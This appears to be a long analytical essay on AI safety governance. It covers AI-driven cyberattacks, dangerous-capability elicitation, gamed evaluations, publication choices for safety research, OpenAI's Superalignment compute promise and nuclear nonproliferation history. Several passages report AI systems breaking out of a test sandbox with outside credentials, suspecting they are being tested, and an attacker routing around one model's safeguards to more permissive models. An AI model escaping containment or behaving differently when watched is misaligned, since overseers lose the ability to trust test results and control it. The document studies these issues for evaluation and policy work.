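Control over access is hard to regain once a tool is public. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC said attackers were using software that connects language models to hacking tools and lets the models work through a task with little supervision. Its developers had intended it for red teaming, in which defenders attack their own systems to find weaknesses.

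One such platform, Artex, was originally open source, so anyone could download its code. Its developer closed the code after somebody used Artex against South Korean banks, but copies remained available. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that Check Point Research, a security group, found 1,608 live installations on the public internet and examined ten whose operators had accidentally left their databases open. One of these operators ran into the safeguards of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and switched to more permissive Chinese models. One company's restrictions therefore protect the public only from abilities that attackers can't get elsewhere.

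The NCSC saw attackers gain speed and persistence at a lower cost, but it did not see a wholly new kind of attack. None of the weaknesses involved were new, and the tools gave the AI agents nothing that a typical attacker would lack. The agency thought established good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, and the attacks were noisy enough to detect easily. One campaign that Check Point examined ran almost without human direction, produced about 400,000 messages between agents and earned its operator nothing.

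The attacks in the NCSC's account differ from the PHP case, where experts used frontier models to exploit flaws that had defeated earlier efforts. So far, cheap open models seem to have helped criminals mainly to repeat old methods on a larger scale. This gives defenders time to use the strongest models first, but only while those models stay hard to get. David Chismon, a co-author of the NCSC post, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

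### Drawing out what a model can do

Before deciding who may use a model, a developer or government needs to know what harm people could do with it. Casual questions can underestimate a model's abilities, because it may refuse, misunderstand or stop early. Testers therefore use elicitation, which means trying to get the model's best performance. They may switch off its safeguards, improve the instructions, supply tools, allow more time, or train the model further on similar tasks.

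Repeated attempts alone can change the conclusion. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten will usually fail a single attempt. With ten attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If an attacker could try ten times and recognise success, testing the model once would badly understate the risk.

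The UK's AI Security Institute recently tested OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards disabled. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had not deliberately left a way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* also reports the NCSC's warning that the network was not a perfect copy of a real one and that the test gave no evidence that the models could evade a capable security team.

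Many elicitation methods are ordinary capability research. If a tester writes software that helps a model keep notes, divide up a long task and recover from mistakes, the software may reveal a dangerous cyber ability, but it may also help the model with accounting. Artex shows that the effect of such software can be large in practice. The NCSC credited Artex and similar tools with "an uplift in capability", even though attackers could run them on existing models without changing the weights.

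A careful test also produces a list of things to improve. Anthropic had teams of experts use Mythos 5.2 on demanding biology tasks. According to the passages from its safety report that Mowshowitz quotes, the model was good at surveying research and analysing data but overestimated how new its ideas were. The teams also had serious trouble with the products and tools around it. A developer could use these findings to build a better research assistant.

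Testers can't avoid the problem by using weak elicitation, because if they leave out a good technique and an attacker later finds it, their reassuring result will have been wrong. They can report that a model passed a danger threshold without releasing the software and prompts that got it there, but then other experts can't check whether the testing was thorough.

### When a test becomes a target

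Some tests for dangerous abilities have also become a way to sell models. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists scores for cyber operations, finding software flaws and designing proteins in the same table as scores for programming and finance. This is understandable, since defenders and biologists want capable models too. But it gives developers a reason to raise the same scores that testers use as warnings.

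If a developer trains a model on tasks like those in the test, the model may become more dangerous. It may instead learn those particular tasks without gaining much general ability, in which case the score exaggerates the danger. Developers can also have an incentive to keep scores low, because a high score may oblige them to add costly safeguards or delay a release. They could do so through weak elicitation or, on a knowledge test such as WMDP, by keeping the model ignorant of the material.

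A related problem is that a model may behave well in a test of dangerous behaviour because it recognises the test. Anthropic placed its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weak sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. Most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. The share in which the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. But Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. The low figure alone therefore can't rule out that the model would behave differently elsewhere, so Anthropic also relies on records of internal use, outside testers and interpretability.

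### What a test can give away

To judge whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, testers need to know which steps are difficult and what a correct answer looks like, so the questions and marking scheme may be more sensitive than anything the model writes. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* warns that tests involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons can leak national security information to a partner. In a cyber test, a realistic copy of a government network could show an enemy how the real one works. A rival can also learn something about how capable the model is from its score alone.

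Evaluators reduce these risks partly through their choice of tasks. Anthropic tested whether a model could find flaws that were already public, so finding them disclosed nothing new. The drawback is that the model's training data may have included descriptions of some of them. The UK institute used a simulated network. Anthropic's biology teams worked with bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people.

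Harmless substitute tasks give only indirect evidence. In the bacteriophage exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without it would take 15 working days, while the corresponding estimate in the Opus 5.5 exercise was 8.4 days. Yet no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These are opinions about a harmless task, and experts have to judge how far they apply to a dangerous one.

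Another precaution is to withhold the test items, which protects secrets and makes it harder to train for the test. On CyScenarioBench, the benchmark of simulated cyber operations that Anthropic used in its access trials, each developer's models get a different set of tasks, so a leak at one company would not spoil the test for the others. But the different tasks also make scores harder to compare. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, and some of that gap may come from differences in task difficulty.

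An outside body can keep the test questions secret and tell the developer or the public only the result. The UK institute, METR and a company called Frontier Design all tested the model behind Fable and Mythos 5.2 before its release. With secret questions, everyone else has to trust the result without seeing what was asked. Rival governments planning a joint test would also each have reason to suspect the other of choosing questions to learn something.

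## Choosing and publishing safety research so that it does not speed up capability

Safety researchers can try to avoid speeding up capability when they choose a project and when they decide who will see the result. Funders and companies can also give safety work its own money, staff or organisation. All of these measures have drawbacks, and some people think they are too weak.

### The rule against capability externalities

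In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) advise safety researchers to minimize capability externalities. A more capable model may avoid accidents, but it can also do more damage, so a project that raises both safety and capability has an uncertain effect on risk. They see little need to accept that uncertainty, because many other people already work on capability, and safety researchers can study the models those people build.

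They propose measuring how much a method improves a safety score and how much it changes a standard capability score. Their example is anomaly detection, or spotting inputs unlike those a model was trained on. A common score is the chance that a detector rates a random unusual image as stranger than a random ordinary one. Better image classifiers tend to do better on this score, so a researcher could raise it just by improving the classifier. But in essays from the same year, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside estimated from the trend that even a perfectly accurate classifier would score only about 88% on anomaly detection. They recommend the existing methods that raise this score while barely changing the classifier's accuracy.

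Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a questionnaire for researchers about their own papers. Researchers describe how their work could hasten dangerous AI. They also say whether it helps with general goals such as reasoning, planning, efficiency or following clear instructions, and whether people with high general cognitive ability tend to be better at the skill in question. A "yes" counts against the project but doesn't rule it out.

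RLHF does badly by these standards, because people prefer smarter models. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest teaching models lasting human values instead of users' preferences about tasks. In cybersecurity, they favour software that detects threats over software that automates break-ins.

The measurements are more dependable than the questionnaire, which relies on researchers' judgement of their own work. Even the advice about human values now looks less useful. The ETHICS results in *Safetywashing*, which Hendrycks and Mazeika later co-wrote, suggest that bigger models would learn much about those values anyway.

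### Is a small externality worth avoiding?

Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF, argued in an online exchange with Hendrycks that avoiding every externality would sacrifice realistic approaches to safety for small delays. He preferred to weigh the two effects:

net benefit = safety progress − *X* × acceleration of AI

Here *X* is the amount of safety progress needed to offset one unit of acceleration. A project with ten units of safety progress and one of acceleration has a net benefit of 10 − *X*, while a project with one unit of safety progress and no acceleration has a net benefit of 1. The first project is better if *X* is less than 9, but a rule against any acceleration would allow only the second.

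Christiano guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored externalities, they would speed up AI by less than 1%, which is about five weeks over ten years. He was more sympathetic to a narrower rule against building bigger models just to study their dangers sooner, since researchers can wait for others to build them.

Hendrycks agreed that the balance between safety and capability is what ultimately matters, but thought that in practice researchers should try to advance capabilities as little as possible. People have strong incentives to make models more capable and can easily persuade themselves that their own project is an exception. His example was InstructGPT, which he thought had made ChatGPT arrive sooner and so drawn billions of dollars into AI.

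That example suggests that averages can mislead, because one influential result could cause more acceleration than hundreds of ordinary papers. But safety benefits may be just as concentrated, and a strict rule could block the few projects that matter most. The example also doesn't fit Hendrycks's own definition well. He counts gains in general ability as externalities but not gains in commercial value, which he considers a much smaller problem, and much of ChatGPT's effect on investment was commercial.

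Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues that no advance in safety or alignment is safe because of its technical content alone, since its effect depends on who uses it and for what. An obedient model can help its user write code for a dangerous AI system, and a truthful one can answer that user's questions. Critch also expects nearly all alignment advances to make powerful AI arrive sooner, because companies quickly use them to improve products and internal tools. He doesn't think this is always bad. Earlier development might, for example, prevent a sudden jump later, when far more computing power would be available.

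Critch is right that a before-and-after capability test would miss these effects. A method could leave every benchmark score unchanged and still help a reckless developer. But his advice to think through how people will use a result is hard to follow, especially for a junior researcher who doesn't know the companies involved. He admits he has no simple procedure to offer.

### The case for stopping

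A 2024 post on an AI safety forum went further, arguing that safety research should stop or be done in private. Its author held that the research was solving easy problems, giving developers the benefits for free, and speeding up capability. In the author's view, today's failures are visible and manageable, and fixing them leaves only failures that people can't foresee. The author also argued that stopping would slow developers down somewhat and leave them to answer to the public for the harm their systems cause.

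One reply was that more than ten times as many people seemed to be working on capability as on safety. If the two groups were equally good at research, moving every safety researcher to capability work would speed it up by less than 10%, and their accidental contribution must be smaller still. Ending publication, however, might halve the pace of safety research. This reply is persuasive about typical papers, but it assumes that safety researchers' ideas are no more useful for capability than anyone else's, which may not be true of RLHF.

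Other commenters doubted that stopping would slow developers much, because customers want reliable models and companies would pay for reliability research themselves. This seems to me the most damaging objection, because developers have the most reason to replace the research they most want for free. A general halt would mainly remove work with no immediate customer, such as research on how future models might deceive their supervisors. The post makes a better case for changing which problems people work on than for stopping. Some commenters drew that conclusion and suggested concentrating on problems that arise only in more powerful systems, though others asked how anyone could study those problems before the systems exist.

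### Publishing in full, in part, late or not at all

Open publication makes a result available to capability researchers, but it also brings criticism, recruits and follow-up work. In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan recommended deciding case by case whether to publish interpretability research openly. They favoured open publication for work with little potential to improve capability, and sharing riskier work first with a small group of trusted people and organisations. They considered basic insights into how networks function the riskiest, and tools for detecting something inside a model less risky. Detection tools can still have other uses, as when Goodfire turned its probes into a training signal (described earlier).

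Sharing a result only within a restricted group keeps it from most capability researchers for a time, but people talk, change jobs and forward documents. It also shuts out newcomers who don't know anyone in the group. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a cross-organisation network whose members would share freely but promise not to use what they learned to advance capability. Such a promise is hard to enforce, particularly when a member's employer builds frontier models.

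Researchers can also publish the conclusion and withhold some of the evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that four outside organisations would assess its models from inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts limit its conclusions. These terms protect secrets, but readers can't check the missing evidence. The assessments are too recent to have much of a track record.

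Delaying publication helps if somebody uses the extra time, as Cloudflare did before the PHP announcement, but details can leak early, as they did in that case. Delaying a result about model design protects little unless safety researchers can use the result in the meantime.

Withholding a result altogether gives the most protection, but then only the people who found it get the safety benefit. Outsiders also can't judge how well secrecy has worked, since successful secrets leave no public record. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thinks that if a project would be harmful to publish, the researchers should probably have chosen a different one. He also thinks that newcomers worry far too much about such harm, and that secrecy would damage a young field more than the occasional capability gain would.

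### Money with conditions

A funder can influence which safety research gets done without employing the researchers. The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute, had £27 million for about 60 projects by February 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that the company's money does not affect which projects the fund selects. Grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million, in fields including economics, game theory and cryptography.

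Under this arrangement, a developer funds research without choosing it. The results could still advance capability, because OpenAI can read published papers like anyone else. OpenAI also sees a division of labour in which frontier companies do the alignment work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, while outsiders pursue more conceptual approaches. If so, outside grants will mostly support conceptual research, which was already the easiest to separate from capability development.

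A stricter funder could pay only for projects that report their effect on capability as well as safety. Applicants would then have less to gain from relabelling capability work as safety research, although they might still choose narrow tests that miss a capability gain.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth

A company can also reserve people and computing power for safety. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team aimed to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people, mainly by building an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

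OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink if the company secured more. If OpenAI had 100 units by then and 400 units two years later, the promised 20 units would be only 5% of the new total. The promise also didn't specify when the team would get the computing power. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one source who said nobody had explained whether the team would get an equal amount each year or almost all of it in the fourth year.

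According to Kahn's half-dozen anonymous sources, the team never received anything close to the computing power it was promised. It drew on OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company revised every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Most said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman soon returned, but one said the team had lacked computing power from the start. According to Tech Brew, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

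Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its remaining members elsewhere in the company. Fortune (2024) reported that more researchers had left by August, including the co-founder John Schulman.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, and the sources' anonymity makes their account harder to check. But Leike's public complaint and the later investigation both support it. The team had a separate name, leadership and purpose, but the people who controlled the chips also had products to launch. A firmer promise would have specified an amount for each quarter and let an outsider verify it.

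Putting safety researchers in the main research group also has advantages. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes describes OpenAI's decision to do this rather than keep them "cloistered", and accepts that critics had reason for doubt. Researchers who work alongside product teams can more easily get their methods into products, but they can also more easily end up doing product work. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they wanted "harmony of safety and capabilities", which is nearly the opposite of separating them.

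Companies do spend heavily on safety when it is part of running their models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports a figure that happens to match the old promise. But this compute is used to monitor current systems, not for long-term research, so it doesn't fulfil the promise.

### Separate organisations

An independent organisation is better protected from a company's product deadlines, but it may gradually start developing capabilities itself. Worries about safety helped motivate the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and all three became leading developers. MIRI did not, but its leaders came to doubt that the technical research they funded would produce results in time, and they turned to advocacy.

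Independent groups also need access to models, which companies can refuse. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that safety advocates should not treat AI companies as enemies, partly because the companies fund safety teams and let them use the latest models. But access can bring back some of the overlap between safety and capability work. In the embedded assessments at OpenAI, Goodfire helps monitor and debug training runs, which may make the next model more capable as well as safer.

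### Deciding whether to publish one result

An interpretability team's discovery about how a language model recalls earlier text could hint at a more efficient design. Something similar led to H3, the design mentioned earlier. Anthropic had studied "induction heads", parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used tasks based on that work to find out why some faster alternatives to the transformer were worse at language.

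In one task, models had to recall which symbol had followed a special marker earlier in a sequence. A transformer-style model scored 100%, while two existing alternatives scored 35.6% and 6.8%. Fu and colleagues designed H3 to have the abilities those alternatives lacked, and it also scored 100%.

They then tested the designs on ordinary text using perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

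| Design | Perplexity | With two transformer-style layers added |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier alternative (GSS) | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 20.6 | – |

On its own, H3 was much better than the earlier alternative but still slightly worse than the transformer. The mixed version of H3 beat the transformer by 1.0 point, but the mixed version of the earlier alternative had almost the same advantage, so H3 accounted for only about 0.2 points of the gain. These figures don't show that interpretability produced a large capability gain. The line of research continued in *Zoology* (2023), a paper on efficient language models that cites both H3 and the induction-heads work.

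The team with the new discovery could compare its options by estimating how many weeks each would bring safety research forward and how likely each is to spread a better design. The figures below are invented and based on the assumption that a successful design would bring dangerous AI forward by 20 weeks.

| Option | Safety gain (weeks) | Chance that the design spreads | Expected acceleration (weeks) | Net gain (weeks) |
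|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 4.0 | 10% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Publish without the design idea | 3.5 | 6% | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Publish everything six months late | 3.0 | 9% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Share with a trusted group | 1.5 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Keep it within the team | 0.5 | 1% | 0.2 | 0.3 |

With these numbers, the team should publish the finding and leave out the design idea. If every chance in the table were three times as high, sharing with a trusted group would be the only option with a net gain (0.3 weeks). The decision depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows well. The team could learn more by training a small model with the new design, but that would itself be capability research.

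Leaving out the design idea may also protect less than the team hopes. Fu and colleagues worked out H3 themselves from a description of what transformers could do, so preventing that would have meant withholding the safety finding as well. I would publish a result like the one behind H3, because the known capability gain was small and other researchers could build on the finding. If a result suggested a way to make training frontier models much cheaper, the team should show it to a few trusted researchers first, because publication can't be undone.

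## Nuclear power, bomb material and test bans: what rivals shared and what they kept

Nuclear energy is the most complete example of governments trying to share one part of a technology while competing over another. From 1946, they looked for a line between peaceful and military work that rivals could respect without trusting each other.

A nuclear bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium, and either can also fuel a reactor. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are forms of an element whose atoms differ slightly in mass, and only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share. Plutonium forms inside reactors when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons, and a chemical process called reprocessing extracts it from the used fuel.

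### Sorting atomic work in 1946

In January 1946 the US secretary of state asked a committee under Dean Acheson to plan international control of atomic energy. Its consultants, led by David Lilienthal and including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, did most of the work. Their plan, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), rejected the simplest arrangement, in which each country would run its own nuclear plants and inspectors would check that nobody made bombs.

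The consultants' example was a reactor that generates power and also produces plutonium. An inspector can count the plutonium but can't see what its owner means to do with it. The consultants thought that while nations competed, a ban on military use would only encourage secret evasion. They therefore wanted an international authority to own and run everything dangerous. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine or built a plutonium reactor would be breaking the rules, whatever the purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge intentions.

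An activity counted as dangerous if it helped to get the raw material, turn it into enough uranium-235 or plutonium of suitable quality, or make that into a weapon. This put uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on explosives under the authority. Countries and companies could freely use radioactive tracers in medicine and run small research reactors. With some supervision, they could also run power reactors on fuel made unsuitable for bombs.

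The results of the safe activities could be separated from those of the dangerous ones, but the safe activities still depended on the dangerous ones for inputs. Safe power reactors needed fuel that only dangerous plants could produce. Those plants would also generate electricity, and the consultants estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous reactor.

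They also expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move. In 1946 enrichment plants were enormous and used huge amounts of electricity, but *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* cautioned that this was "not a law of nature". The authority would have to do its own research, because inspectors who only policed others' work would soon fail to recognise new dangers. The report acknowledged that even explaining the plan to other countries carried a risk, because passing on any American knowledge could speed up a rival's bomb.

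The arrangement was never tried. Bernard Baruch took a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, adding penalties that no country could veto. Under his plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected it. In August President Truman signed a law that stopped the United States from sharing nuclear information even with Britain, a wartime partner in building the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb three years later.

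### The hope for denatured fuel

The plan was to "denature" the fuel for safe power reactors by adding an isotope that made it unsuitable for bombs but left it usable for power. Isotopes of an element behave alike chemically, so ordinary chemistry can't remove the added isotope. The consultants thought a country that seized the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

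Some of the public took this for a complete solution. In April 1946 the State Department (1946) published a correction by 12 scientists, including Oppenheimer, from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. They estimated that a country would need one to three years to build separation plants and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, but might need only months if the plants already existed. They thought it unwise to count on even one year unless other countries could be reasonably sure that there were no such plants. They added that for some materials denaturing would weaken a bomb without preventing it.

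Denaturing therefore delayed a weapons program by an amount that depended on what the country had already built in secret. The idea later held up less well for plutonium than for uranium. According to the Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*, the United States successfully tested an explosive made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962 but kept this secret until 1977. Such plutonium contains more of the isotopes that make weapon design harder. The test is an imperfect check on the 1946 idea, because "reactor-grade" then covered a wider range of material than it does now. But it showed that a country could not treat plutonium as harmless just because its mix of isotopes made weapon design harder.

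Dilution still works as a barrier for uranium. Mark Hibbs, writing in Squassoni's *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (2021), says the fuel in most power reactors is about 5% uranium-235, which is far too dilute for a bomb. But an enrichment plant can undo the dilution.

### Atoms for Peace and the Agency

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would pass it on for peaceful use. Under the programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied other countries with research reactors, fuel and training. The Soviet Union offered similar help to its own partners, and both superpowers were competing for influence by sharing civilian nuclear technology.

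The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 with both the United States and the Soviet Union as members. Article II of its Statute requires it to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, so far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. Article XII lets its inspectors examine plant designs, check records and account for nuclear material, but only in projects that the Agency assists or that countries place under its safeguards.

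Nations owned the plants and inspectors looked for misuse, which was close to the system the 1946 consultants had rejected. Safeguards can reveal that material has gone missing, but they can't stop its owner from taking it. The Agency also never became the large bank of nuclear material Eisenhower had described, so most sharing went through agreements between individual governments.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

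The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the line between peaceful and military work a legal duty for most of the world. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These are the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The main terms are these:

| Article | What members agreed |
|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states will not give weapons to anyone, or help states without them to make them |
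| II | All other members will not acquire or make nuclear weapons |
| III | Those other members accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, and exporters supply them only under safeguards |
| IV | Every member has a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and members will exchange equipment, materials and information as fully as possible |
| V | Other members may share in any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions |
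| VI | Members will negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming |
| X | A member may leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests |

Articles II and IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty let a country get much closer to a bomb than the 1946 plan would have. A member may not build a weapon, but the treaty doesn't forbid it to enrich uranium or extract plutonium under safeguards. It can legally come within reach of a bomb and then withdraw under Article X. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and first tested a weapon in 2006.

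The two superpowers cooperated closely on the treaty, which served their shared interest in keeping bombs from everyone else. It did little to separate peaceful from military work between the two of them, since both already had bombs. Article I doesn't forbid one nuclear-weapon state from helping another with weapon design, because its ban on assistance applies only to states without nuclear weapons.

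Having similar weapons also made it easier for the superpowers to share civilian research. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* notes that Nixon and Brezhnev signed an agreement on the peaceful uses of atomic energy in June 1973. The agreement covered fusion and fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume. The same knowledge would have been far more sensitive in a country that had no plutonium.

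Fewer countries have built nuclear weapons than officials feared. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 more might do so within a decade. According to *Preventing an Era of Nuclear Anarchy*, by Brewer, Dalton and colleagues, nine countries have them today, and only North Korea has joined the group in the past 25 years. The treaty is only part of the explanation. Brewer and colleagues stress that American promises to defend allies also gave several capable countries less reason to build their own.

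Reactor design helped too. Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which operators must shut down to refuel, so removing fuel is harder to hide. Their plutonium is also usually less attractive for weapons than plutonium from some other reactor types. Hibbs reports that the IAEA safeguards more than 200 light-water reactors and has never concluded that anyone diverted plutonium from a safeguarded power reactor to make an explosive. This is good evidence that inspection works at declared power stations, but it doesn't cover secret plants such as those in Iraq and Iran.

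### Why enrichment resists separation

An enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and making the fuel involves most of the work towards the bomb. Imagine 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which 7 are uranium-235. Enriching them means removing the other atoms. If the process loses none of the 7, the numbers are:

| Share of uranium-235 | Atoms left | Atoms removed so far |
|---|---|---|
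| 0.7% (natural) | 1,000 | 0 |
| 4% (reactor fuel) | 175 | 825 |
| 20% | 35 | 965 |
| 90% (weapons-grade) | about 8 | about 992 |

Starting with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, enrichment to reactor fuel removes 825 atoms, while going from 20% to 90% uranium-235 removes only about 27. Counting atoms slightly exaggerates how much of the work comes early. Engineers instead measure effort in separative work units. By commonly published figures, about two-thirds of the effort needed to reach 90% is complete at reactor grade and about nine-tenths at 20%.

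A country with a large stock of reactor fuel and the plant that made it is therefore much closer to a bomb than a country starting from ore, even if its programme has been entirely peaceful. Governments can still limit the level of enrichment, the size of the stock and the number of machines. The 2015 agreement with Iran, which went well beyond the treaty's requirements, capped enrichment at 3.67% and the stock of enriched uranium at 300 kg. Enrichment could still lead to a bomb, but the limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make one, so that others could notice and respond. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60%. In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites.

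The 1946 warning about new enrichment methods also came true. Gas centrifuges need far less electricity than the wartime plants and can fit in ordinary industrial buildings, which makes them easier to hide. In the 1970s, a scientist serving Pakistan's programme stole enrichment know-how from a civilian project in the Netherlands. That know-how was useful for making a bomb without modification.

### India's explosion in 1974

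India used a civilian research reactor to produce plutonium for a nuclear explosive. Canada had supplied the reactor, CIRUS, in the 1950s, and the United States had supplied the heavy water it needed to run. Both agreements limited the use of these supplies to peaceful purposes. India extracted the plutonium from the reactor's fuel in its own plant and used it in an underground explosion on 18 May 1974.

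India called this a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied that it had broken its promises. It had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the reactor was not under IAEA safeguards. The supply agreements allowed only peaceful uses, so the dispute was about India's intentions. The 1946 consultants had wanted to avoid that kind of argument. Their scheme would have prohibited an Indian reactor that could make plutonium in quantity, whatever India said it was for.

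The superpowers had themselves made the idea of a peaceful nuclear explosion respectable. Both had studied using nuclear explosives to dig canals and reservoirs, and Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised other members the benefits. Less than seven weeks after India's test, they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974), which limited weapon tests to 150 kilotons (the energy of 150,000 tonnes of TNT) and left peaceful explosions for a separate agreement. That agreement, signed in 1976, applied the same limit to individual peaceful explosions, since a larger one could have served as a forbidden weapon test.

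The Indian test and the theft for Pakistan alarmed supplier governments, which began to examine their exports more closely, as Hibbs describes. The main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which Washington and Moscow agreed on conditions for nuclear sales and on restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The group moved the line between shared and restricted technology back towards the one drawn in 1946, but used export rules instead of international ownership. Those rules couldn't undo what India had already learned, and India tested weapons again in 1998.

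It is hard to say how many years foreign help saved India, which had able physicists and might have built a suitable reactor itself. But other countries could help India build a bomb without giving it a weapon design. They supplied a reactor and heavy water in return for a promise of peaceful use, and India used them to make the plutonium.

### Reactor safety after Chernobyl

Rivals found it easier to share information about accidents. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government made no public announcement until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected radioactive fallout. Within five months, IAEA members had agreed on two conventions, one on early notification of accidents and one on assistance.

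Under the notification convention, a country whose accident could send dangerous radioactivity across a border must promptly report the time, place and nature of the accident. It must also supply details such as the likely cause, the amount of radioactivity released and the weather. These facts help neighbours decide whether to keep children indoors or destroy contaminated milk, but reveal almost nothing useful for making bombs. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

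Operators went further in 1989, when they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators at a meeting in Moscow. Its members report incidents to one another and send teams to review each other's power stations. They had a strong common interest in safety because another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all reactors. Members might learn from one another that a valve sticks or that a control room alarm is confusing. Such lessons can help a competitor run its plant more safely, and perhaps more profitably, but they don't help it build a weapon.

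Secrecy did damage even here. Soviet experts gave the IAEA a long and unusually frank account of Chernobyl in August 1986, but it put most of the blame on the operators. In 1992 the Agency's safety advisers revised their view and gave more weight to the reactor's design. Under some conditions, inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down could briefly increase its power. Tests at another Soviet plant had revealed this in 1983, but this had not led to proper safeguards at Chernobyl. The Soviet Union had developed this type of reactor from those that made plutonium for its bombs, and a culture of secrecy surrounded both. Information about failures was technically easy to separate from bomb-making, but people inside the system still had to be willing to share it.

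### Safety experiments without full tests

Weapon testing was harder to divide into safety and capability work, because a test that shows whether a bomb is safe can also show how it works. In 1958 experts from both sides met in Geneva to study how to detect secret tests. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, they concluded that 160 to 170 staffed posts on land and ten ships could detect and identify explosions as small as one to five kilotons. Eisenhower then offered to halt testing for one year if the Soviet Union did the same. The resulting moratorium lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing.

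American weapon designers were worried at the time about one-point safety. A bomb uses ordinary explosives to start its nuclear reaction. If a crash or fire sets those explosives off at a single point, a one-point-safe bomb will produce no significant nuclear explosion. The Office of the Historian's *Arms Control and Disarmament* lists a 1959 letter that passed on the Joint Chiefs' concerns about the moratorium and weapon safety.

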